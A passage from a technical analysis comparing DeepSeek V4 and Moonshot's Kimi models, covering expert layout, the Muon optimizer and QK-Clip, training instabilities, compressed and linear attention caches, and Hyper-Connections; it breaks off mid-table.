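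Moonshot then tested how much the extra heads helped by training pairs of small models on the same number of tokens, one with as many heads as layers and one with twice as many. Doubling the heads lowered the validation loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot decided that this did not justify the extra computation, since it wanted K2 to work as an agent, and agents accumulate long texts. The case for 64 heads would be much weaker for a chatbot that mostly answers short questions.

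Halving the attention heads also more than offsets the memory reads added by the extra experts, according to Shaowei Liu's estimate of the weights each processor has to read while the model is generating text. He assumes that 128 processors share the experts. With V3, each processor holds two routed experts per layer and the shared one, or about 7.5 GB. With K2, it holds three and the shared one, or about 10 GB. But every processor also needs its own copy of the attention weights, and halving the heads makes that copy about 5 GB smaller. Each processor therefore reads about 2.5 GB less with K2 than with V3, even though K2 is a much larger model. The estimate leaves out communication between processors and applies to the type of processor that Moonshot was using.

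### Two smaller changes

DeepSeek made the first three layers of V3 dense. Moonshot found that tokens were hard to spread evenly over the experts only in the first layer, so it kept that layer dense and used experts in the other two.

Moonshot also dropped V3's expert groups. DeepSeek had placed V3's experts in groups on eight machines and allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them, which limits the traffic between machines. Shaowei Liu argues that, with the experts spread over so many processors, grouping does less to even out the load than moving busy experts around and keeping spare copies of them. He also expects the model to be better without groups, because the router can choose from more combinations of experts. Neither he nor the K2 report gives a measurement for this.

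### What DeepSeek did next

When K2.6 came out, DeepSeek was about to replace MLA with CSA and HCA in its own flagship, V4. V4-Pro keeps parts of the old design. It compresses the queries to 1,536 numbers, as V3 does, and reserves 64 numbers for the rotary position embedding.

DeepSeek kept its expert design in V4, with what it describes as minor adjustments. V4-Pro has 384 experts, the same number as Kimi K2, though DeepSeek credits no one for that choice. The rest of the layout differs from Kimi K2's, with six experts per token instead of eight and each expert one and a half times as wide. By Moonshot's definition, V4-Pro's sparsity is 64, a value Moonshot tested and rejected. V4-Flash has 256 experts, the same number as V3.

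DeepSeek also removed the limit on how many machines a token can use, nine months after Moonshot did so in K2. DeepSeek gives no source for this either, and mentions only that it redesigned how it divides the work among processors. Unlike V3 and K2, V4 has no dense layers, and in its first three layers a fixed formula assigns experts to each token according to the token's number in the vocabulary.

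DeepSeek did not follow Moonshot on the number of attention heads, and V4-Pro still has 128. Moonshot objected to that number because of the computation it requires on long texts. This is probably less of a problem for V4, where each head has far fewer cache entries to score.

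## Moonshot's optimizer work inside DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek trained nearly all of V4's parameters with Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot had adapted for large language models. Muon came from a group around the researcher Keller Jordan, though some press coverage calls it Moonshot's invention. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented it as an optimizer for the hidden layers of neural networks. They put the gain in sample efficiency at more than 30%, meaning a model needs less training data to reach the same quality.

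Their results were for small models, and it was unclear whether the gain would hold for large ones. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) made two changes to Muon and used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model at Moonshot. Moonshot then used Muon for the much larger Kimi K2 in July 2025, and DeepSeek used it for V4 in April 2026.

### From AdamW to Muon

Most labs, including DeepSeek before V4, had trained their models with AdamW. AdamW updates each parameter separately. It keeps one running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It then multiplies the result by the learning rate, a small number that controls the speed of training, and subtracts the product from the parameter. Because of the division, a parameter whose gradient is always around 0.001 moves about as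 far as one whose gradient is always around 1. AdamW also shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each step, which is called weight decay.

Most of a model's parameters belong to matrices, though, and a matrix acts as a whole when it turns one vector into another. Muon therefore computes one update for the entire matrix. For a matrix *W* with *n* rows and *m* columns and its gradient *G*, V4's version works as follows:

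1. **Momentum.** It keeps a matrix *M* that accumulates past gradients, and at each step replaces *M* with 0.95 *M* + *G*, so older gradients gradually fade. It then computes 0.95 *M* + *G* once more from the new *M*, which gives extra weight to the latest gradient.
2. **Orthogonalisation.** It replaces the result with an approximately orthogonal matrix *O*.
3. **Rescaling.** It multiplies *O* by 0.18 · √max(*n*, *m*).
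4. **Weight decay and update.** It replaces *W* with (1 − *ηλ*) *W* − *ηO*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay.

For V4-Pro, *η* is at most 0.0002 and *λ* is 0.1, so weight decay takes no more than 0.002% off each weight per step.

The second step distinguishes Muon from older optimizers. Any matrix can be written as *UΣV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect vectors and *Σ* stretches them along different directions by amounts called singular values. In a typical update, a few singular values are much larger than the rest. If one is 10 and another is 0.1, the update changes the layer a hundred times as much in the first direction as in the second. Orthogonalisation sets all the singular values to 1, which leaves *UV*ᵀ, so the layer also learns in directions where it would otherwise hardly change.

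Muon is sometimes described as a "second-order" optimizer, which is misleading. Second-order methods, strictly speaking, use second derivatives, which show how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Muon uses only gradients. The label probably comes from its relationship to Shampoo, an older optimizer that multiplies the gradient by matrices built from past gradients, as a rough substitute for second derivatives. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient *G* = *UΣV*ᵀ, its update is

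(*GG*ᵀ)^(−1/4) *G* (*G*ᵀ*G*)^(−1/4) = *U* *Σ*^(−1/2) *Σ* *Σ*^(−1/2) *V*ᵀ = *UV*ᵀ,

which is what Muon computes without momentum. NVIDIA groups Muon with Shampoo under the looser term "higher-order".

DeepSeek still uses AdamW for the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into next-token probabilities, and for a few small components. Moonshot makes the same split. In V4-Pro, AdamW trains roughly 2 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters.

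### V4's two-stage iteration

Calculating the singular values of every matrix at every training step would take too long. Muon instead uses the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications and additions, the operations that AI processors do fastest. It first divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is larger than 1. It then repeatedly replaces the matrix *X* with

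*aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*.

If *X* = *UΣV*ᵀ, then *XX*ᵀ = *UΣ*²*U*ᵀ. The iteration therefore leaves *U* and *V* unchanged and turns each singular value *σ* into *aσ* + *bσ*³ + *cσ*⁵. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* must be chosen so that the singular values move towards 1.

Jordan's group chose the coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. With these, a very small singular value grows to almost three and a half times its size at each step. Singular values never settle at 1, because a value of 1 becomes 3.4445 − 4.7750 + 2.0315 = 0.701 at the next step. Once they are large enough, they keep moving between about 0.68 and 1.2.

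Moonshot kept these coefficients and used five steps. DeepSeek uses them for eight steps, then switches to 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for two more. The second set adds up to 1, so a singular value of 1 stays at 1. The formula's slope there is 2 − 4.5 + 2.5 = 0, so a small error *e* shrinks to about *e*²/2 in one step.

The table follows a singular value that starts at 0.01.

| Step | Coefficients | Singular value |
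|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.010 |
| 1 | First set | 0.034 |
| 2 | First set | 0.118 |
| 3 | First set | 0.400 |
| 4 | First set | 1.093 |
| 5 | First set | 0.699 |
| 6 | First set | 1.116 |
| 7 | First set | 0.724 |
| 8 | First set | 1.086 |
| 9 | Second set | 1.006 |
| 10 | Second set | 1.00002 |

Moonshot's five steps would leave this singular value at 0.699, about 30% below the target of 1. DeepSeek's last two steps bring any singular value between 0.68 and 1.2 to within 0.2% of 1. DeepSeek's longer first stage also helps with very weak directions, because a singular value that starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.47 in five steps.

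It is unclear whether this precision improves the model. When Liu and colleagues used ten steps instead of five, the matrices came closer to orthogonal but the model performed no better. DeepSeek says its last two steps stabilise the singular values at 1, but does not report measuring how this affects the model.

The extra steps add little computation. At the largest batch size, each of V4-Pro's experts processes about 1.5 million tokens per training step on average, so the ten iterations for one of an expert's matrices add about 1.7% to the arithmetic of training that matrix.

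### What Moonshot added

The original Muon had no weight decay. Liu and colleagues found that its advantage over AdamW shrank as they trained larger models on more data, because the weights and the layers' outputs kept growing. Some became too large for the 16-bit format to represent precisely. Muon is prone to this because an orthogonalised update stays the same size even when the gradient is tiny.

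Moonshot tested the remedy by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size. Muon without weight decay learned fastest at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original Muon and AdamW. Moonshot acknowledges in its paper that other developers added weight decay to Muon at about the same time.

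Moonshot's other change concerns the size of the updates, which it measures by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry. Orthogonalisation makes the RMS depend on the shape of the matrix. Suppose *O* has *n* rows and *m* columns, with *n* ≥ *m*, and all *m* singular values are 1. The squared entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values, which here is *m*. There are *nm* entries, so the average squared entry is *m*/(*nm*) = 1/*n*, and the RMS is 1/√*n*. For a matrix with more columns than rows, the same argument gives 1/√*m*. The RMS is therefore 1/√max(*n*, *m*).

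An expert matrix in V4-Pro measures 7,168 by 3,072, so its update would have an RMS of 0.012. The RMS would be 0.044 for a 512 by 128 matrix, the size of one head's key matrix in Kimi K2. With a single learning rate, the small matrix's weights would change 3.7 times as fast as the large one's. Moonshot warns that large matrices could then learn too little while small ones make training unstable.

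Multiplying by √max(*n*, *m*) gives every update an RMS of 1, whatever the shape of the matrix. Moonshot then multiplies by 0.2, because AdamW's updates usually have an RMS between 0.2 and 0.4. In a short test on an 800-million-parameter model, adjusting the factor for each matrix's shape instead of using the same factor for all of them lowered the validation loss from 2.812 to 2.789. In another test, Moonshot tried RMS values from 0.05 to 0.8, and 0.2 and 0.4 did clearly better than the others. Kimi K2 also uses 0.2. DeepSeek chose 0.18 for V4 and doesn't explain the difference, which is probably too small to matter.

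Because Muon's rescaled updates are as large as AdamW's, a lab can switch to Muon and keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this reason for the rescaling. The rescaling may have been the most useful part of Moonshot's paper for DeepSeek, which had tuned AdamW for several earlier models and would otherwise have needed an expensive search for new settings.

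PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, includes a version of Muon that offers Jordan's original scaling, which is the default, and Moonshot's as separate settings.

### The evidence for Muon

To measure the saving, Liu and colleagues trained five pairs of dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with only about 52% of the computation. Such comparisons often overstate the new method's advantage because researchers tune AdamW carelessly. Moonshot searched for the best AdamW settings and used them for Muon too, so any bias probably favoured AdamW.

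The 52% figure may not apply to much larger models. In the curves Moonshot fitted to its results, the loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.052) for Muon and *C*^(−0.054) for AdamW, where *C* is the amount of computation. Taken literally, this means AdamW slowly catches up as models grow. The exponents are too close together to tell whether this effect is real, but training V4-Pro took almost 28,000 times as much computation as training the largest of these test models, so even a small difference could matter.

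Moonshot also tested Muon on Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Moonlight uses the architecture of a small version of DeepSeek-V3, with minor changes. Moonshot chose that architecture because it performed well and DeepSeek had published scores to compare against. DeepSeek later followed the Muon paper that reported this test.

Moonshot trained a second model, Moonlight-A, with the same settings except that it used AdamW. The table compares both models, after 1.2 trillion tokens, with DeepSeek's small model after 1.33 trillion.

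| Test | DeepSeek's small V3 (AdamW) | Moonlight-A (AdamW) | Moonlight (Muon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 41.4 | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.8 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 31.4 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.7 | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Moonlight scored higher than its twin on ten of the eleven tests Moonshot ran, with the largest gains in programming and mathematics. This is good evidence for Muon, although it comes from a single pair of training runs. However, the optimizer was not the main reason for Moonlight's lead over DeepSeek's model. On five of the six tests in the table, the gap between the two AdamW models is larger than the gap between the twins. Those two AdamW models have nearly the same architecture, so most of the gap between them presumably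 comes from Moonshot's training data.

Muon helped less with models already trained with AdamW. When Moonshot fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the Muon version scored 85.8 on GSM8K and the AdamW version 89.8. Liu and colleagues concluded that Muon is more useful in pre-training than in fine-tuning. That would be a reason for DeepSeek to introduce Muon with V4, which it pre-trained from scratch, rather than in an update to V3.

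### Splitting the work between processors

Muon is harder than AdamW to run on thousands of processors. AdamW updates each parameter using only that parameter's gradients, so a lab can split a matrix across processors and have each one update its own piece, but Muon's orthogonalisation step requires the whole matrix.

In Moonshot's solution, each processor collects the missing pieces of the gradient, computes the update for the full matrix and keeps only its own part. This adds at most 25% to AdamW's communication, and usually much less. Muon also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running total per parameter instead of two averages.

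DeepSeek took the update rule from Moonshot but built its own system for running it. The system assigns whole matrices to processors so that each processor has about the same amount of work. Outside the experts, no processor handles more than five matrices. Because the matrices differ in size, some memory is wasted, but usually less than 10%. DeepSeek also rounds the experts' gradients to 16 bits before sending them between processors, which halves that traffic.

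### Exploding attention scores

In Moonshot's larger models, Muon caused some attention scores to grow far too large. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When scores reach the hundreds, a head can end up attending to only one token.

*Kimi K2* attributes exploding scores to growth in the query and key matrices. Each score is a dot product, so it can't exceed the lengths of the two input vectors multiplied by the largest singular values of the two matrices. The layer normalises its inputs, which limits their lengths, so the scores can explode only if those singular values grow.

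Moonshot suspects that Muon makes this more likely because its updates are equally strong in all directions, and the weights it trains are spread over more directions than those trained with AdamW. Under this hypothesis, an update is more likely to line up with a direction in which the matrix is already strong and strengthen it further. The score depends on the product of two such matrices, so the growth would multiply.

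In Moonlight, the highest scores passed 100 in some layers early in training but later came down without intervention. Only about one score in 10,000 was that high. But when Moonshot used Muon to train a model with 53 billion parameters, the highest scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error) and sometimes makes training fail.

K2 was going to be about twenty times as large as that model. The usual remedy is to normalise the queries and keys, but Moonshot couldn't do this with multi-head latent attention, as the previous section explained. It also rejected capping the scores, because the dot products can still grow too large before the cap takes effect.

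Moonshot's own solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it finds the highest score *S* that each head produced. If *S* is above a threshold of 100, it multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by √*γ*, where *γ* = 100/*S*. For a head with a highest score of 400, *γ* is 0.25, so both sets of weights shrink by half, and the same text would then produce a highest score of 100.

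In multi-head latent attention, all the heads share one position key, so shrinking it to fix one head would also affect heads whose scores aren't too large. QK-Clip therefore leaves that key unchanged and multiplies the clipped head's position query by the full *γ*, which shrinks the position part of the score by the same factor as the rest.

Moonshot combined Muon with QK-Clip, named the result MuonClip, and used it to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads exceeded the threshold at least once. After that, all the scores stayed below 100, so QK-Clip made no further changes.

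Moonshot has not published a run of K2 without QK-Clip, which would have been very expensive, so it is not certain that K2 would have failed without it. But the scores were held at the limit of 100 for roughly the first 30% of training, which suggests that they would have gone higher. QK-Clip also appears to do no harm. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, Moonshot lowered the limit to 30 so that QK-Clip took effect more often, and the loss hardly changed.

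### Why V4 does without QK-Clip

DeepSeek considered QK-Clip for V4 (crediting it to the wrong Moonshot paper) but didn't need it, because V4 no longer uses multi-head latent attention. In CSA and HCA, each cache entry is a vector that serves as both key and value. The layer doesn't have to rebuild a separate key for each head, so it can normalise the entry.

V4 normalises each head's query and each cache entry just before comparing them. It divides each vector by its RMS and multiplies each number by a learned weight. The vectors have 512 numbers, so if the learned weights are all 1, each vector has a length of √512 and the dot product of two of them is at most 512. The usual division by √512 then limits scores to about 23. The learned weights can raise that limit, but the size of the query and key matrices no longer affects it.

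This is simpler than QK-Clip, which has to check every head after every step. Moonshot needed QK-Clip because it combined Muon with an attention design taken from DeepSeek. DeepSeek adopted Muon just as it was replacing that design.

### Loss spikes in V4

V4's training was still unstable. DeepSeek reports loss spikes and says that going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. It traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make worse. Normalising queries and keys could not prevent these values, since it affects only the attention layers.

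DeepSeek used two remedies. The first, Anticipatory Routing, keeps the latest changes to the model from affecting the router's choices. At training step *t*, the model processes the text with its current parameters but uses experts chosen with the parameters from a few steps earlier. To avoid loading two versions of the model at once, the software fetches the text for step *t* a few steps early, chooses the experts with the parameters current at that point, and stores the choices until step *t*.

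Training takes about 20% longer while Anticipatory Routing is active, so DeepSeek doesn't leave it on. When the software detects a loss spike, it rolls training back a short way, uses Anticipatory Routing for a while and then returns to normal training. DeepSeek describes the total overhead as negligible, but doesn't say how many spikes there were.

The second remedy limits the numbers inside each expert. V4's experts use a formula called SwiGLU, which uses two matrices to produce two lists of numbers from the input. It passes one list, the gate, through a smooth function and then multiplies it by the other, so two large numbers can produce a huge one. DeepSeek capped the gate at 10 and kept the other list between −10 and 10, which keeps every product between about −100 and 100. It did this throughout the training of both V4 models, following OpenAI's gpt-oss.

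DeepSeek says that neither remedy hurt performance, but that it doesn't fully understand why they work. It published them partly so that others could investigate.

These problems seem to conflict with DeepSeek's statement that Muon improved training stability, since DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Muon didn't necessarily cause the problems, though. V4-Pro is much larger than V3 and differs from it in many other ways, and Moonshot trained K2 with Muon and saw no spikes. Muon may well have made V4 more stable than AdamW would have, but DeepSeek has published nothing that shows this.

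### The missing comparison

DeepSeek also credits Muon with faster convergence, again without comparing it with AdamW at V4's scale. In the V4 report, V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most tests with less than half as many parameters, but DeepSeek attributes this to better architecture, data and training methods together. It also trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text as V3, which could account for much of the improvement.

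Better evidence appeared three months after V4. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Muon did at least as well as AdamW on both at the normal batch size. With larger batches, Muon's results kept improving, while AdamW's didn't. The gains were largest in programming and common-sense reasoning. AdamW was still better for one type of weight, in a kind of layer that V4 doesn't have.

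The result for large batches is the most relevant to V4. Larger batches let a lab use more processors at once and finish training in fewer steps, as long as the model still learns as much from each token. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with batches of up to 75.5 million tokens and V4-Pro with up to 94.4 million. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* includes experiments with batches of 50 and 75 million tokens, and the larger size is close to V4-Flash's maximum.

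Its two large models each took about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ by the usual estimate, roughly 200 times as many.

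## Problems the two labs solved in different ways

Every lab that builds large transformers has to deal with the computing resources attention needs on long texts and with the way signals change as they pass through dozens of layers. DeepSeek and Moonshot worked on both problems in 2025 and early 2026 and developed different methods. DeepSeek used its methods in V4. Moonshot tested its own, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and Attention Residuals (AttnRes), on research models with up to 48 billion parameters, but K2.6 still uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) and ordinary residual connections. This section therefore compares the labs' research programmes rather than the models they released in April.

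### How V4 shortens the cache

MLA makes each cache entry small, but the model still keeps an entry for every token and compares each new token with all of them. In V3.2, DeepSeek used DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) to reduce the number of comparisons. A small network, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens, and the attention step uses only those with the highest scores. This saves computation but not memory, because the indexer may select any of the entries for a later token.

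V4's Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) also shortens the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the steps for V4-Pro:

1. **Compression.** The layer merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. The entry is a weighted average, and each of the 512 numbers has its own weights, which the layer computes from the tokens. The average also takes in the four tokens before, so neighbouring entries overlap.
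2. **Scoring.** The indexer has 64 small heads and its own compressed keys of 128 numbers. The score of entry *s* for token *t* is Σ *w*(*h*) · max(0, *q*(*h*) · *k*(*s*)), where the sum covers the heads *h*, and the queries *q* and weights *w* come from token *t*.
3. **Selection.** The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. **Attention.** The 128 main heads attend to those entries and to a sliding window, which holds the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

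The sliding window is necessary because a token can only attend to compressed entries that were complete before it. Without the window, a token couldn't attend to the earlier tokens in its own group of four. Recent tokens also tend to matter most for predicting the next one.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. A million-token text becomes about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them without an indexer. HCA also has the same sliding window. V4-Pro starts with two HCA layers and then alternates the two types, so the model gets a few passages in some detail from one layer and a coarse view of the whole text from the next.

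Even with selection, CSA's computation grows with context length because the indexer has to score every entry. At a million tokens there are 250,000 entries, and scoring them takes 64 × 128 × 250,000, or about 2 billion, multiplications per layer for each new token. The attention that follows takes only about 150 million, whereas attending to all 250,000 entries would take about 33 billion. The indexer therefore saves much more computation than it uses, but it still accounts for most of the computation in a CSA layer. DeepSeek runs it at four-bit precision.

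DeepSeek began training V4 with dense attention, which V4-Flash used for the first trillion tokens and V4-Pro for longer. It introduced sparse attention when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length, after a short stage to prepare the indexer.

### The size of V4-Pro's cache

DeepSeek gives the size of V4-Pro's cache only in relation to other designs, but the absolute size can be calculated from the dimensions. In each entry, 64 of the 512 numbers carry the position and take two bytes each. The other 448 take one byte each, so an entry takes 576 bytes. The table is based on the assumptions that the indexer's keys take half a byte per number, which is the precision at which the indexer runs, and that the alternation starts with CSA.

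| Part of the cache at 1 million tokens | Entries per layer | Bytes per entry | Layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA entries | 250,000 | 576 | 30 | 4.32 GB |
| CSA indexer keys | 250,000 | 64 | 30 | 0.48 GB |
| HCA entries | 7,800 | 576 | 31 | 0.14 GB |
| Sliding windows | 128 | 576 | 61 | 0.004 GB |
| All | | | | 4.9 GB |

DeepSeek reports that V4's cache is about 2% the size of the cache for grouped-query attention with eight shared keys and values. With 61 layers, that design needs 250 GB for a million tokens, so V4's 4.9 GB is consistent with the reported ratio.

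DeepSeek also says that V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache. If V3.2 has 61 layers and stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, as V3 does, its cache is 70 GB at two bytes per number, and V4-Pro's is 7% of that. But if DeepSeek assumed that V3.2 uses V4's mix of one-byte and two-byte numbers, plus one-byte indexer keys of 128 numbers, V3.2 needs 47 GB and the ratio is 10.5%. The same calculation gives V4-Flash a 3.4 GB cache, which is 7% of V3.2's and matches DeepSeek's figure.

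K2.6's cache takes up about 18 GB at its full context of 262,144 tokens, so V4-Pro can hold nearly four times as much text in a little over a quarter of the memory. Most of this difference comes from compression, and part of it comes from lower precision.

### A memory of fixed size

Moonshot replaced most of the cache with a fixed-size memory. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA in October 2025, six months before V4.

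KDA is a form of linear attention. Each head keeps a 128-by-128 matrix *S* instead of a list of keys and values. In the simplest linear attention, the layer stores a token with key *k* and value *v* by adding *kv*ᵀ to *S*, and reads from *S* for a later token with query *q* by computing *S*ᵀ*q*. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, reading with one of them returns exactly the value stored under it. But a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such keys. Beyond that, the stored values interfere with each other, and simple linear attention has no way to remove any of them.

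KDA therefore clears and corrects the memory as it goes. For each token, a head works as follows:

1. **Forgetting.** It multiplies each of the 128 rows of *S* by its own number *α* between 0 and 1.
2. **Looking up.** It computes *S*ᵀ*k*, the value that the memory currently returns for the new key.
3. **Correcting.** It adds *βk*(*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ to *S*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. This moves the stored value part of the way towards the new one.
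4. **Reading.** It outputs *S*ᵀ*q*.

The first three steps together are

*S*(*t*) = (*I* − *βkk*ᵀ) Diag(*α*) *S*(*t* − 1) + *βkv*ᵀ,

where *I* is the identity matrix and Diag(*α*) has the 128 forgetting rates on its diagonal. Suppose a tiny memory has two rows with one number each, 4 and 6, and the forgetting rates are 1 and 0.5. The memory decays to 4 and 3. If the new key is (1, 0), the memory returns 4 for it. With a new value of 10 and *β* = 0.5, the head corrects half of the error of 6, and the memory becomes 7 and 3.

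The correction step, known as the delta rule, is older than KDA. Gated DeltaNet, the design Moonshot started from, combines it with a single forgetting rate per head. KDA's 128 rates let a head keep some features for a long time and quickly drop others. The head computes the rates and *β* from the current token, so the model learns when to forget. *β* is still one number for the whole head, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, so KDA can't correct some features more strongly than others.

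A KDA layer with 64 heads, as in K2.6, would hold about a million numbers in its memory. An MLA layer stores that many for 1,820 tokens and about 550 times as many for a million.

### Kimi Linear

A model with KDA alone would be bad at retrieving exact details from long texts, so Moonshot combined it with full attention. Kimi Linear has one layer of MLA, DeepSeek's attention design, after every three KDA layers. Only the MLA layers have a cache that grows with the text, which cuts the cache's size by up to 75%. The MLA layers use no position encoding, because the gradual forgetting in the KDA layers gives the model information about word order.

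Moonshot chose the ratio by training small models with different mixes. The table shows their perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error.

| KDA layers per MLA layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (MLA only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The results for 1, 3 and 7 differ only slightly. Moonshot chose 3 because it did as well as 1 while using fewer resources. With 15, the model performed worse than with MLA alone.

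For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One used only MLA, one was Kimi Linear, and one replaced Kimi Linear's KDA layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The last five rows of the table show results on long texts.

| Test | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
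| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| RepoQA (searching code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench V2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat full MLA in most comparisons, which is impressive for a model with a quarter of the cache, but the abstract overstates this as a win "across all evaluated tasks". In the report's own tables, MLA scored higher on three of the eight long-text tests and, after fine-tuning, on LiveBench and EvalPlus. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid has an equally small cache but scored lower than MLA on long texts, so KDA's finer control over forgetting seems to matter there.

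Kimi Linear's speed advantage over MLA grows with the length of the text. Up to about 16,000 tokens, the two took about the same time to read a prompt. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear was 2.9 times as fast at reading and more than twice as fast at writing, with one request at a time. The often-quoted sixfold speedup in writing (1.84 milliseconds per token instead of 11.48) assumes that the operator uses the memory Kimi Linear saves to process more requests at once. In one place, Moonshot describes that speedup as theoretical.

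It was less clear whether the gain in quality would hold for much larger models. In tests with up to 1.7 billion active parameters, Kimi Linear needed about 14% less computation than MLA to reach the same loss. But in the curves Moonshot fitted to these results, MLA's loss falls slightly faster as computation increases. If extended, the curves would meet at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what training Kimi K2 took. The largest test run used about 2,000 times less computation than that, so a tiny error in either slope would move the meeting point a long way. Moonshot went ahead with the design anyway, and Kimi K3 is essentially Kimi Linear scaled up to 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

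### What each design gives up

V4 loses detail about any passage that has left its 128-token window. It no longer has the individual tokens, only averages over a few of them in the CSA layers and over 128 in the HCA layers. A CSA layer can also miss a passage entirely if the indexer scores it too low. In return, the model keeps some record of every part of the text, and the quality of that record doesn't decline as the text gets longer.

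In a KDA layer, by contrast, all the stored information has to share the same limited space. Moonshot tested this with small two-layer models that had to repeat a random sequence backwards, recall values stored under given keys, or keep track of 64 stacks of items. KDA did better than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, another linear design, at lengths up to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, which has forgetting but no delta rule, failed all three tasks. These sequences are short, though, and Kimi Linear relies on its MLA layers for exact recall. A version of Kimi Linear trained on 5.7 trillion tokens scored 94.8 on RULER at a million tokens.

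The MLA layers also limit the savings. If a 61-layer model of K2.6's width used Moonshot's ratio, its 15 or so MLA layers would need a cache of about 18 GB for a million tokens, or 10 GB with DeepSeek's lower precision. The 10 GB figure is about twice the size of V4-Pro's cache, and those layers would also compare each new token with all one million earlier tokens.

V4's design is more complicated to operate. Many requests to a model start with the same long document, so DeepSeek saves the cache to disk and reuses it. The compressed entries from CSA and HCA are simple to save and reuse, but saving the sliding window at every position would take about eight times as much space. An operator can instead save the window at intervals, or not save it and recompute the last 7,808 tokens (128 for each of 61 layers) when a request comes in.

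Neither lab has tested its method against the other's. Zhang and colleagues discuss DSA in their review of earlier work, along with two other sparse designs from 2025, DeepSeek's NSA and Moonshot's MoBA, but MLA is the only DeepSeek method in their experiments. They argue that sparse attention is better at retrieving details but has to store the full cache. The storage requirement applied to DSA, but much less to CSA, which DeepSeek published half a year later. They also suggest combining sparse and linear attention in future models.

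The V4 report doesn't cite *Kimi Linear*. It also offers less evidence for its attention design than Moonshot does for KDA. On LongBench-V2, V3.2's base model scored 40.2, V4-Flash's 44.7 and V4-Pro's 51.5, but these models also differ in size, training data and optimizer. The scores show that models with compressed attention can do well on long texts, but not how much it improves or worsens those results compared with MLA in the same model.

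### Hyper-Connections

The second problem is how to combine the outputs of a network's layers. With ordinary residual connections, each layer receives the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of 1, so it can't give one earlier output more weight than another. The sum also tends to grow from layer to layer, so later layers have to produce larger outputs to have any influence.

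Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, proposed Hyper-Connections as a more flexible alternative. The model carries several parallel vectors, or streams, instead of one. V4 uses four. If the rows of the matrix *X* are the four streams, a layer *F* updates them as follows:

*X*(new) = *BX* + *CF*(*AX*).

The four numbers in *A* combine the streams into one input for the layer. The four numbers in *C* determine how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and the 4 by 4 matrix *B* mixes the streams with each other. The layer still works with a single vector of the usual width, so Hyper-Connections add very little arithmetic. The model computes the 24 numbers in *A*, *B* and *C* partly from the current streams, so they differ from token to token.

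Most of the benefit comes from *B*. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, DeepSeek, 31 December 2025) reports that mixing the streams with *B* lowered the loss by 0.022, and that adding learned versions of *A* and *C* brought the total reduction to 0.027.

But *B* also makes training unstable. A signal from an early layer passes through every later layer's *B*, so the matrices multiply. Suppose there are two streams and every layer has this matrix:

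| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
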